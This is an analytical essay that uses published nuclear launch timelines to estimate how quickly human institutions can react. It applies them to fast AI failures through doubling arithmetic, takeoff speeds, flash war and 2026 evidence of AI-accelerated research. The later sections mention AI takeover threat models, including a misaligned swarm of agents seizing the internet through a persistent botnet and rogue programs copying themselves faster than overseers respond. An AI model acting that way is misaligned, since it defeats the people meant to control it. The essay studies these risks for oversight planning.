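# Nuclear launch decision windows and Boyd's OODA loop as measures of how fast human institutions can react

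## How a nuclear launch decision is fitted into minutes

The United States has a procedure that lets its president decide, within minutes of a missile warning, whether to respond with nuclear weapons. The president's part of this procedure is the decision window, which runs from the first briefing on an attack to the last moment at which crews could still carry out an order before the warheads land. Published estimates range from two minutes to just under ten. People often treat these figures as the fastest a human institution can make a grave decision, because few decisions are as large and hardly any are as thoroughly rehearsed.

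If minutes are the fastest a state can decide on anything grave, the figure also raises the question of whether an AI system could fail faster than that. Software acts in fractions of a second and can run on thousands of machines at once. The people responsible for it have to notice that something is wrong, agree on what it is and find somebody with the authority to act. Nuclear launch is a tempting way to estimate their speed because analysts have studied the decision step by step, but how useful the comparison is depends on what happens in those minutes.

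### Reflex, judgement and institutional tempo

The quickest part of the procedure is done by reflex. In *Loose cannons*, Bruce Blair (2020) recalls his time as a launch officer for Minuteman missiles, which the United States keeps in underground silos. He and his crewmate drilled so often that they could fire scores of them within one or two minutes of receiving an order. They only had to compare codes and turn keys, with no decision to make.

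A duty officer in a warning centre has to say how sure she is that the data show a missile rather than sunlight. According to Blair, she has three minutes to do this.

Institutional tempo is the time an organisation needs to get from the first signal to authorised action. In a nuclear launch, this includes the duty officer's judgement, the telephone calls, finding and briefing the president, the president's choice, the identity check, writing and sending the order, and the crew's drill. An institution can be slow even when everyone in it is quick, because so much of its time goes on handovers between people.

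Military writers often describe this kind of speed with the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), devised by the American fighter pilot and strategist John Boyd. In a launch decision, satellites and radars observe, warning teams and briefers orient, the president decides, and missile crews act, although Boyd meant much more by the loop than a sequence of steps.

### Flight times and warning sensors

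The missile's flight time sets the outer limit on the decision. An intercontinental ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes, then coasts in an arc for most of the journey. The trip from Russia to the United States takes around 30 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). A missile from a submarine closer to the American coast might arrive in half that time. In *Night of Murder*, the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis estimates that it would need only about ten minutes on an unusually low path, called a depressed trajectory.

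Infrared satellites can detect such a launch almost at once, from the hot exhaust while the engines burn. Ground radars can detect the missile only after it has climbed into their view. American practice is to seek detection by both before treating an attack as confirmed, because two sensors that work on different physical principles are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. The military calls this dual phenomenology.

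The best public description of this machinery comes from Strategic Instruction 534-16, issued in September 2011 by US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces. Peter Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026) summarises the redacted text, which his Nautilus Institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act in 2018. The radars are in Alaska, on Cape Cod, in California, in Greenland and at Fylingdales in England, and another characterises attacks. Two ground sites process the satellite data in parallel, and if the data lines or computers fail, crews report by voice.

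Under the instruction, warning consists of detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch from background noise such as aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means using the missile's course and origin to determine whether it threatens anyone of concern to the United States. Notification means getting the result to the command centres. Each step involves a trade-off against false reports that operators can adjust, but according to the instruction, the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated".

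Commanders balance speed against accuracy differently depending on the weapon. For shorter-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, they chose speed and accepted more false reports, a policy called "assured" warning. For an attack on North America, the instruction requires information that is timely, accurate and unambiguous. Hayes doubts that anyone can have all three, because information in a crisis is normally degraded, and he thinks that planning on unambiguous information is often misleading, if not delusional. In the timeline below, every minute that analysts spend removing ambiguity reduces the president's time to decide.

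### Who decides, and between which options

In the United States, the president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Advisers may offer advice, but according to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

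If the sensors pick up an attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers. The commander of Strategic Command explains the options for retaliation. A military aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a case with communications equipment and a book of prepared war plans. The president carries the "biscuit", a card with codes that prove the president's identity. The president has time to pick a plan from the book, but can ask Strategic Command to draw up a new one only "time permitting", according to the primer. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision."

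The time pressure comes from one option, launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. Official American texts often call this "launch under attack", though some writers reserve that phrase for an attack that has been more firmly confirmed. The alternative is to ride out the attack and decide on retaliation after the warheads have landed. In principle, this gives a president hours, because submarines at sea would survive and bombers could have left their bases. But the military feared that the chain of command might not survive to give the order.

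Only launch on warning needs a decision within minutes. People who say the president has six minutes to decide on nuclear war are assuming that the president wants to keep this option open.

### Blair's timeline, minute by minute

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), a four-page document, is the fullest public account of those minutes. It covers one scenario, a launch of land-based missiles from Russia, and its timeline starts when the missiles leave the ground.

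An American infrared satellite detects the missile's exhaust plume within one minute of launch. The engines burn for four to seven minutes, so the missile is still under power when the data reach the warning teams. These teams work at NORAD (the joint American and Canadian command that guards North American airspace), Strategic Command, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and a few other sites.

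By minute 4, the teams at NORAD and Strategic Command must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. Their commanders learn of the apparent threat at the same time.

If the answer is medium or high, officials spend the next five minutes, from minute 4 to minute 9, reaching the president and connecting whichever advisers they can find. The Pentagon centre may first ask the secretary of defense for approval to notify the president, but goes straight to the president if the secretary is unavailable. Strategic Command may reach the president first, and Blair mentions that its commander might ring the president's mobile phone.

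The briefing runs from minute 9 to minute 10. The commander of Strategic Command describes the threat, sets out the response options and their consequences ("mainly civilian casualties in Russia"), and recommends an option.

The president deliberates from minute 10 to minute 17. Briefers pass on updates, and the president may consult other people. About a dozen senior figures, including the secretaries of state and defense, should be on the line by now, but Blair notes that some fail to join in time, both in exercises and in real events. Those who do join listen in silence unless the president asks for their views.

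During the same period, somewhere between minutes 10 and 15, the ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight. The warning teams can then confirm the attack, and computers refine their predictions of where the warheads will fall.

Between minute 17 and minute 17.5, the president tells the Pentagon war room which option to carry out, and the war room challenges the president to prove their identity with the codes. From minute 18 to minute 20, the staff there write and send the launch order. It is about half as long as a tweet and contains the launch time, the chosen option, the codes that unlock the weapons and the codes that prove the order is genuine. It goes directly to the crews of submarines, silos and bombers, and no intermediate commander has to approve it.

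Between minutes 20 and 22, the crews authenticate the message, set the targets, unlock the missiles and transmit the launch signals. The silo missiles launch in a staggered salvo between minutes 22 and 27. The first Russian warheads explode on American soil between minutes 27 and 30.

On Blair's schedule, American submarines do not begin firing until minutes 35 to 40, at a rate of one missile every fifteen seconds from each boat, and bombers release their weapons eight to twelve hours after the Russian launch. The deadline at minute 17 therefore does not apply to most of the American arsenal. It exists for the missiles in silos, which cannot move out of the way.

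### The subtraction

The president's seven minutes are a remainder. They are what the flight time leaves over when every other step has taken its share.

| Step | Minutes after launch | Minutes used |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Warning teams make their first assessment | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Staff reach the president and advisers | 4 to 9 | 5 |
| Commander briefs the president | 9 to 10 | 1 |
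| **President deliberates** | **10 to 17** | **7** |
| War room checks identity and takes the order | 17 to 18 | 1 |
| War room writes and sends the order | 18 to 20 | 2 |
| Crews authenticate, target and unlock | 20 to 22 | 2 |
| Silo missiles leave | 22 to 27 | 5 |

The steps before deliberation take ten minutes and the steps after it take another ten. With the first impact at minute 27, that leaves seven minutes to deliberate, or eight if the count starts when the briefing begins.

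The American system's full response takes much longer than the decision window. About 21 minutes pass between the satellite's first signal at minute 1 and the first missile leaving its silo at minute 22, even after decades of rehearsal and with one person choosing from a menu that others wrote in advance. A comparison between nuclear command and any other institution should set these 21 minutes against the other institution's whole response, because the seven-minute decision window covers only one person's thinking time.

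The president may also have less than the full seven minutes to consider a confirmed attack, depending on when radar confirms it. If confirmation comes at minute 10, the president has all seven minutes to think about an attack that both satellites and radar have detected. If it comes at minute 15, the president spends the first five minutes considering a war on satellite evidence alone and has only two minutes left after radar confirms the attack.

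The decision window has no exact start or end. Blair allows up to five minutes for finding the president, but a president already at a desk with the phone in hand might gain several of those minutes for the decision. If the order came three minutes late, the same schedule would have the salvo running from minute 25 to minute 30 and warheads beginning to arrive at minute 27, so some missiles would get away and others might not. Losses would grow with each minute of delay past the deadline rather than coming all at once.

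A shorter missile flight disrupts the procedure more than any of this. The steps before and after the president's decision take about twenty minutes in total, so a submarine-launched missile with a flight of ten to fifteen minutes would land before they were finished, even if the president decided instantly. Staff could shorten some steps, but Blair concludes in *Loose cannons* that such an attack would still leave too little time to launch on warning at all. He thinks cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast would probably escape detection for their entire flight.

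### Why other estimates differ

*Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, a timeline Jeffrey Lewis wrote for the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative in August 2017, gives the president "at best 2-3 minutes to weigh options and consider alternatives". The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts expect less than ten minutes. A few months after publishing the timeline with the seven-minute gap, Blair wrote that the war rooms have one minute to brief the president, who then has "roughly six minutes". Ronald Reagan also spoke of six minutes. A 2016 article by Lewis has four minutes in its title.

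Much of this spread is about what each writer counts. The ten-minute figure is a ceiling, and it covers absorbing the information, reviewing the options and deciding, so it takes in the briefing that Blair books separately. His eight minutes from the start of the briefing fit comfortably under it. Lewis charges the thirty minutes first with establishing that an attack is under way, including the check for a false alarm, and then with the time needed to launch. If the president's clock starts only when that check is complete, a figure of two or three minutes is close to what Blair's own schedule leaves after a late radar confirmation. I would not press the match too far

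, since the two men may simply assume different lengths for the same steps.

All of these figures are estimates, because nobody has launched on warning and there is no public record of how long a president took in a full exercise. They all come to a few minutes, and the differences between two, six and nine minutes are smaller than the uncertainty about whether staff would reach the president on time.

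### What is official and what comes from insiders

The outline of the procedure is well documented in official sources. The Congressional Research Service describes the president's sole authority, the emergency conference, the codes and the role of Strategic Command, drawing on a Defense Department handbook and statements by former commanders. Instruction 534-16 covers the sensors, the reliance on both infrared and radar, and who assesses an attack. The commander of NORAD does so for North America, and Strategic Command is ready to take over if the responsible command cannot do it. The instruction is fifteen years old, and Hayes warns that a newer one may have replaced it, but a U.S. Space Force directive (2022) still gives the warning units the same mission within the same integrated system.

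The evidence for the number of minutes is much weaker. The instruction deals with warning and ends at notification, so it could not settle how long a president has to think. It contains ten measures the military uses to grade its warning reports. According to Hayes, they concern matters such as the delay between a sensor's signal and the report, the time needed to get confirmation from a second kind of sensor, and the time left before impact. The censors blacked out the numbers, which would have let an outsider check the first third of Blair's timeline.

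Readers depend largely on Blair for the rest. He worked in a launch centre in Montana during the nuclear alert of 1973 and as a support officer for the airborne command post, and he later spent much of his career interviewing senior nuclear commanders. In the mid-1980s he wrote a study of command and control for the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress. Blair says that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger confiscated it. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that collects declassified documents, reports that the Pentagon classified the study so highly that nobody has been able to find it. Blair's knowledge was probably real, but outsiders cannot check it.

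Even Blair, an insider, gave slightly different accounts of who briefs the president on the options. In October 2019 he named the commander of Strategic Command. In January 2020 he named the deputy director for operations at the Pentagon centre, a one-star general, or an assistant with the rank of colonel, and said Strategic Command supplied additional information. The timings were the same in both accounts. The congressional paper does not provide an independent check on the last steps, because it quotes Blair for the claim that the war room would execute an order "in a minute or so" and that Minuteman missiles would fire in two minutes.

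### Russia and China

Russia faces the same flight times but may handle them quite differently. The Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) puts the flight of strategic missiles at 15 to 30 minutes, which leaves either side minutes to decide. It adds that Moscow has never explicitly stated a preference for waiting until after an attack. More detailed evidence, from notes by Gennady Khromov, nevertheless suggests that Moscow prefers to wait. Khromov had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s, and his notes were published on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), the research site of the analyst Pavel Podvig.

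Khromov distinguished three forms of retaliation that Western writers tend to conflate. A *vstrechnyy udar* is launched before any enemy warhead has landed, so it corresponds to launch on warning. An *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* starts after the first warheads have exploded, while the attack continues. An *otvetnyy udar* comes after the country has ridden out the attack. According to Khromov, the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning. It treated the *otvetnyy udar* as its main option, partly because this gave leaders more time, and in the early 1980s it spent heavily on hardening missiles so they could fly out through nuclear explosions.

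The Soviet designers used the minutes of warning for a reversible step. On an alarm, the leadership could issue a "preliminary command", which raised the readiness of the forces and made a launch physically possible, presumably by removing some locks. The command also authorised the military to retaliate if certain conditions were met. Confirmed nuclear explosions on Soviet territory appear to have been a necessary condition. Leaders therefore did not have to make an irreversible decision before the first impact. Podvig adds that the General Secretary did not hold sole authority. The American concept of a decision window, which closes when missiles can no longer leave before impact, hardly applies to such a system.

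Podvig says "we don't really know" whether Russia has a launch-on-warning option today. Vladimir Putin has described a scenario that sounds like one, but Podvig is sceptical, because Russia's geography prevents it from getting the double confirmation by satellite and radar that the Americans count on, and better equipment would not change that.

HotAir's *Could U.S.-Russia tensions go nuclear?* (2015), an article reposted on an American political blog, gives Russia a much-reduced window of 2 to 4 minutes and attributes the reduction to the collapse of the country's warning satellites. The figure deserves little weight now, because it assumes that Russia would launch on warning and because Russia has since put up new satellites. Four of the six launched may have been operational in January 2026, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Early warning* page. Four are enough for continuous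 coverage of the likely launch areas, though reliable detection would probably take ten. The count of four is itself uncertain, since the site's *Blog archive* has a post of 28 December 2025 on a satellite segment "not in good shape" and another, four days later, on satellites that "may not be dead yet".

China is building the sensors for a quick response. Andrew Erickson (2025), summarising the Pentagon's December 2025 report on Chinese military power, notes that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch and that an alert can reach a command centre in three to four minutes. Those times are close to the first entries in Blair's timeline, but they don't cover how long Chinese leaders would then take to decide.

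### India and Pakistan

Missile flight times between India and Pakistan are too short to leave any time for a launch decision. Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003) calculated in *Early Warning in South Asia* that a missile could fly from a likely launch site to a likely target in as little as 300 seconds. A Scientific American article drawing on their work gives five minutes for a missile on a low path from a Pakistani air base to New Delhi. Lewis gives slightly longer times for particular weapons, with a Pakistani Shaheen reaching New Delhi in about seven minutes and an Indian Pralay reaching Islamabad in less than six.

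According to the magazine, a radar of the type India imported from Israel could detect such a missile and work out its course within 110 seconds of launch. In a five-minute flight, that leaves 190 seconds to judge whether the signal is genuine, find the prime minister, explain the situation, choose a response, send the order and launch. American staff once needed eight minutes just to establish that a warning was false. Lewis thinks it extremely unlikely that either prime minister would hear of a launch before the missile arrived.

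Rana Sanaullah, an aide to Pakistani Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif, has claimed an even shorter interval. According to The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan* (2025), he said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an Indian BrahMos cruise missile, fired at the Nur Khan airbase during the fighting of May 2025, carried a nuclear warhead. This is one politician's remark, made when his government had reason to stress the danger of the Indian strike. It also covers only the time to identify the weapon, which is one step towards a decision. The flight itself would have taken longer. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* puts the flight time of a BrahMos from northern or central India to Pakistani territory at two to five minutes.

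Two decades earlier, Mian and colleagues concluded that satellites and radars would give India and Pakistan roughly equal warning, at best enough to confirm that the signals were genuine, with no time for leaders to consult or deliberate. Any response within the flight time would have to be "predetermined and automatic". If that response were a launch on warning, they saw a significant likelihood that a false alarm would start a nuclear war.

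## The view that minutes are the human limit and machines can fail faster

One argument about AI starts from the nuclear launch procedure. Nuclear-armed states had a strong incentive to respond quickly, because they could lose their silo missiles if the order came late. After decades of work on the problem, they still needed minutes. Software can act in a fraction of a second and copy itself as it goes, so some AI failures would be over before anybody with authority had decided what to do.

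The president's seven minutes to deliberate are weak evidence that minutes are the human limit, because planners wanted the president to have as long as possible. They did want to shorten the other steps, which still take 14 of the full response's 21 minutes on Blair's timeline. If an organisation that rehearses constantly needs 14 minutes for those steps, an AI company that has never practised shutting down its systems will probably need longer.

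Most institutions are far slower than nuclear command. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which held a key meeting on emergency use of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the final trial results came out. The delay was possibly due to a rule that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions with Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

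### How a slow controller loses control

In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), Anders Sandberg makes the argument using control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots. A controller measures something, compares it with a target and corrects it. If the correction comes late, it fits a situation that has already passed. Someone who steers a boat with slow reactions turns too far one way, then too far the other. If the delay grows or the target moves faster, the controller can't follow the target at all. Sandberg warns that this can happen suddenly and leave a system "worse than useless".

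He applies the same reasoning to institutions. An empire cannot hold a province if the rebels can dig in before the capital hears of the revolt and its army arrives. An organisation will probably fail to deal with any challenge that develops faster than its leaders can notice, understand and react to it.

On this account, control depends on how fast the controller is relative to the thing it controls. If both became ten times faster, nothing would change. Computers widen the gap because they speed up the process but not the people overseeing it. They also remove friction, the costs and delays that used to limit feedback in business and on networks.

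People can also lose control when each part of a system works properly but the whole misbehaves, or when the parts fail to coordinate. Blair's account includes a small example of poor coordination, when senior officials do not join the emergency conference in time. Sandberg thinks a nuclear missile's flight between Moscow and Washington leaves just about enough time for a call on the "red phone", while a flight between Islamabad and Delhi leaves very little time to deliberate at all.

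### The arithmetic of a doubling failure

A simple formula puts numbers on the gap. Suppose a failure doubles in size every *T*, where its size might be the number of machines a worm has infected or the number of copies a rogue program has made of itself. If people take a time *D* to respond, the failure meanwhile grows by a factor of

2^(*D*/*T*).

The table applies this to the president's seven minutes and to the 21 minutes of the whole launch response.

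| Doubling time | Growth in 7 minutes | Growth in 21 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds | 49 doublings (saturation) | 148 doublings (saturation) |
| 1 minute | 128 times | about 2 million times |
| 7 minutes | 2 times | 8 times |
| 1 hour | 1.08 times | 1.27 times |
| 1 day | 1.003 times | 1.01 times |

The 8.5-second doubling time is the usual figure for the early spread of the Slammer worm in 2003. Forty-nine doublings would turn one infected machine into more than 500 trillion, so a real worm would run out of vulnerable machines long before then. If there were a million of them, a worm at that speed could reach them all in twenty doublings, or just under three minutes. A failure that doubles once a day, at the other end of the table, barely grows while a president deliberates.

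The same formula gives the condition for a timely response. Call the failure's starting size *N*₀ and the largest size people can tolerate *N*₁. They respond in time if *N*₀ × 2^(*D*/*T*) is less than *N*₁. Dividing both sides by *N*₀ and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

*D* < *T* × log₂(*N*₁/*N*₀).

Suppose a failure starts on ten machines and its operators can tolerate it on up to ten thousand. It reaches that limit after about ten doublings, so the operators have 85 seconds to stop it if it doubles every 8.5 seconds, 70 minutes if it doubles every seven minutes, and ten days if it doubles daily.

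Because of the logarithm, a higher tolerance for damage adds surprisingly little time. Operators who could survive a millionfold increase instead of a thousandfold one would only double their deadline. Halving the speed at which the failure spreads would also double it, and might be much easier. Early detection has a similarly limited effect. Catching the failure on one machine instead of ten gains a little over three doublings, which is 28 seconds at Slammer's speed but more than three days for a failure that doubles daily.

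*D* has to cover the whole delay, including the detection lag (the time before anyone responsible recognises that something has gone wrong) and the time a countermeasure takes to work. The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but real outbreaks slow down as they run out of targets.

Some failures do not grow. An AI agent may delete a company's records in one step, and a faulty update may reach a million machines at once. In those cases, the condition is that people respond before the damage is complete.

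### Fast, moderate and slow takeoffs

The most extreme version of the argument concerns an AI system that improves itself. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the transition from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable a "takeoff", and he sorted takeoffs by how long they last and what people could do in the meantime.

A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which gives institutions time to debate, legislate and correct their mistakes. A moderate one lasts months or years, so people can still act but have little time for deep analysis or difficult negotiations. Sandberg therefore expects plans made beforehand to matter most. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, which is too short for human decisions to make much difference.

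Only the quickest of Bostrom's fast takeoffs would finish sooner than the launch procedure. A takeoff lasting three days would give officials about 200 times as long as the 21-minute launch response, yet Bostrom still counts it as too fast for people to deliberate. This makes sense because the two situations call for different kinds of decision. An American president chooses from a book of prepared plans, in response to an event that staff have rehearsed for decades. Officials facing an AI takeoff would have to decide a case that no earlier instruction settles, and they might first have to agree that a takeoff was happening.

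The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gives some idea of how long people need to judge a new problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the crisis running ten times faster, so that it lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They quote his brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations and wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". One participant's memory can't establish how long a government needs, but it suggests that governments may need longer than minutes when a problem is new, which makes the worry about AI worse.

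Whether a fast takeoff could happen is another matter. Bostrom described the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply the effort. Once the system supplies most of it, each improvement increases the effort available for the next, and progress speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as fast.

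Bostrom thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, might be low because a new human-level system could quickly exploit extra hardware or read everything on the internet. Critics replied that developers would already have done both on the way to human level. The critics were right about reading, at least, because developers trained today's language models on much of the internet long before the models could do research. This removes one source of a sudden jump, but not the feedback between capability and effort.

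### Flash war

A failure can also escalate quickly without any system improving itself, if two systems react to each other. In a "flash war", automated forces on opposing sides each treat the other's latest move as a threat and respond to it, and the fighting moves faster than the commanders on either side can react.

Paul Scharre, who had worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, warned in *Army of None* (2018) that machines can fail faster than humans can react. He compared the danger to the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. Exchanges can suspend trading and cancel some trades, but Scharre pointed out that war has no referee to call a halt. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer had made a similar argument in the journal *Survival* in 2017.

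Speed alone does not cause a flash war. The replies also have to escalate, and whether they do depends on rules that each side writes in advance and keeps secret from the other. Suppose each side takes ten seconds to reply and uses 20% more force than it has just faced. By the doubling formula, the level of force doubles every 38 seconds, and after seven minutes and 42 replies it has risen about 2,000-fold. If each reply were instead 20% weaker than the last attack, the same 42 replies would reduce the fighting to almost nothing.

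Competition makes it hard to slow such systems down. Sandberg observes that as drones get faster, the human pilot becomes the slowest part of the system, yet people need time to exercise moral responsibility. A commander who expects the enemy to automate has a reason to take people out of the loop first. This reasoning is sound, but the case for flash war still rests mostly on the analogy with markets. Nobody knows whether military planners would write rules that escalate a conflict, or whether they would notice if their rules combined with an enemy's to escalate it.

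### Missiles set the deadline

The argument is weakest where it treats the launch window as a human limit, because the missiles' flight time sets the deadline. If a missile needed an hour to arrive, the same staff steps would leave the president about 40 minutes, but that would not show that a human institution needs 40 minutes to make a grave decision. The seven-minute window shows how little time American governments were willing to accept.

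The true minimum could be shorter or longer than seven minutes, and no real case exists to settle the question. With a better telephone system and a shorter menu of options, a president might be able to make the same choice in one minute. Or perhaps seven minutes are too few for a sound decision, and the procedure guarantees only that somebody will give an order.

The 14 minutes of staff work are better evidence, because officials wanted to shorten them, but they also depend on choices. A government that insists on reaching one particular person has to spend time finding them. An engineer who disconnects a misbehaving server doesn't need a president's permission, and can usually reconnect it an hour later if the alarm was false.

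Some of the delay comes from waiting for information rather than from human slowness. Sandberg points out that nobody, however fast they think, can decide rationally before there is enough information. Even a president who thought instantly would have to wait for radar confirmation or act on satellite data alone. The earliest moment for a decision depends partly on how much uncertainty the decision-maker will accept.

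Automated defences face the same problem. A program that cuts off a suspicious AI agent within a second has only a second's worth of evidence, so it will either stop harmless agents or let some dangerous ones continue.

### How fast AI was improving in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, a rapid takeoff was no longer purely theoretical, because AI companies had begun to use their models heavily to build new ones. That September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation. He warned that, if unchecked, AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it.

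Anthropic's own assessments were more cautious at first. Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains the threshold for dramatic acceleration in the company's safety policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

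Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached that line, according to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). In September it still found no sustained doubling due to AI. But in the safety document it published that month with its model Claude Opus 5.5, it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

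METR, a Berkeley non-profit that assesses AI risks, soon arrived at a higher figure after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It reported on 5 November that test scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate includes several unreleased models. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but said this share was very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

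The 1.9 figure is uncertain, and METR itself thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

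Cotra concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Nicholas Zinner, 2026) reports that the company announced this on 10 November in a filing for its stock-market listing, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the filing concerned the direction of the company's research and the earlier statement concerned a single model.

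### Faster progress and runaway progress

A doubled pace could still level off. Tom Cunningham, Lukas Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training hardware. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1.

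Each is roughly the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithms have improved about threefold a year and research effort has grown at about the same rate. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests, and existing studies suggest a value of about 6.5 for the effect of better algorithms on capability. The effect of AI on research effort therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

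Their rough estimate since the arrival of coding agents is 9%, which gives the whole loop a strength of about 0.6. In a simplified calculation, one unit of progress from people and hardware leads to another 0.6 of a unit, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 units. At a strength of 1 or more, the total would grow without limit. METR's finding of a doubled pace is therefore compatible with a loop too weak to cause runaway growth.

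Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, because they consider their calculation rough and think the loop is getting stronger. A shortage of human judgement, experimental hardware or data might still limit the acceleration. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck over the following twelve months, but the researchers changed their minds several times during the assessment and had little confidence in that conclusion.

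If the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation in Cotra's article leads to superintelligence within a year. Such reasoning quickly produces extreme results. Suppose one block of progress takes a year, the next equal block takes six months, the next three, and so on. However many blocks follow the first, they all fit into one more year. After sixteen halvings, a block would take eight minutes, about as long as a president has from the start of the briefing to the decision.

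AI development is currently far too slow to produce a new generation of models in seven minutes. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of its unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October, so new generations arrive a month or two apart. The company would have to work thousands of times faster to reach seven minutes, and each training run would still need time on physical chips. Developers can improve a finished model more quickly by giving it better tools or instructions, but nobody has shown that this alone would sustain an acceleration.

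The 2026 evidence therefore bears on what Bostrom called a moderate takeoff, where governments and companies have months to respond. The danger measured in minutes comes from what increasingly capable systems might do once they go wrong. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, though he gives no calculation for this. His scenario is still a plausible way for both timescales to apply, since a capability that took months to develop could be used in minutes.

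### Physical action takes time

Physical processes can remain slow even when software is fast. Sandberg notes that machinery responds slowly compared with computers, and that in many physical systems the delay grows with size. A program might design a weapon in an hour, but people or machines would then have to obtain materials, build it and move it. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than drug development, where researchers must wait for experiments.

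This helps only if people can still intervene during the wait. A failing system might use existing equipment that accepts commands over a network, such as a power grid or a weapon. It might also complete the irreversible step before the slow one. Missile crews, for example, can send the launch signal within moments, and nobody can call the missile back during the half hour it takes to arrive.

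## The view that institutions can act faster by deciding in advance

Officials spend much of the time in a nuclear launch settling a question they left open until the missiles were in the air. Institutions can settle some questions earlier with a pre-set response, an action that somebody authorises beforehand and that starts when a stated condition is met. People or machines then only have to recognise the condition. On this view, the limit of minutes applies to fresh judgement, meaning a decision made on the spot about a case that no earlier instruction settles. An institution that had decided months before what to do could respond to a fast AI failure in seconds.

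Blair's timeline shows roughly how much time deciding in advance could save. Suppose a president had ordered in peacetime that crews should fire whenever the warning teams reported high confidence in an attack. Nobody would then have to find and brief the president, wait for a decision or verify the president's identity, which takes 14 of the 21 minutes. The first missiles could leave their silos about eight minutes after the Russian launch instead of 22. But ground radars do not detect the attack until minute 10 at the earliest, so the faster procedure would start a nuclear war on satellite evidence alone.

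### Air-defence crews and Iran Air 655

Even without automation, people make some grave decisions in less time than the presidential window allows. Air-defence crews take a few minutes or less to decide whether to shoot, because their commanders have already given them the authority. In the best-documented case, on 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board.

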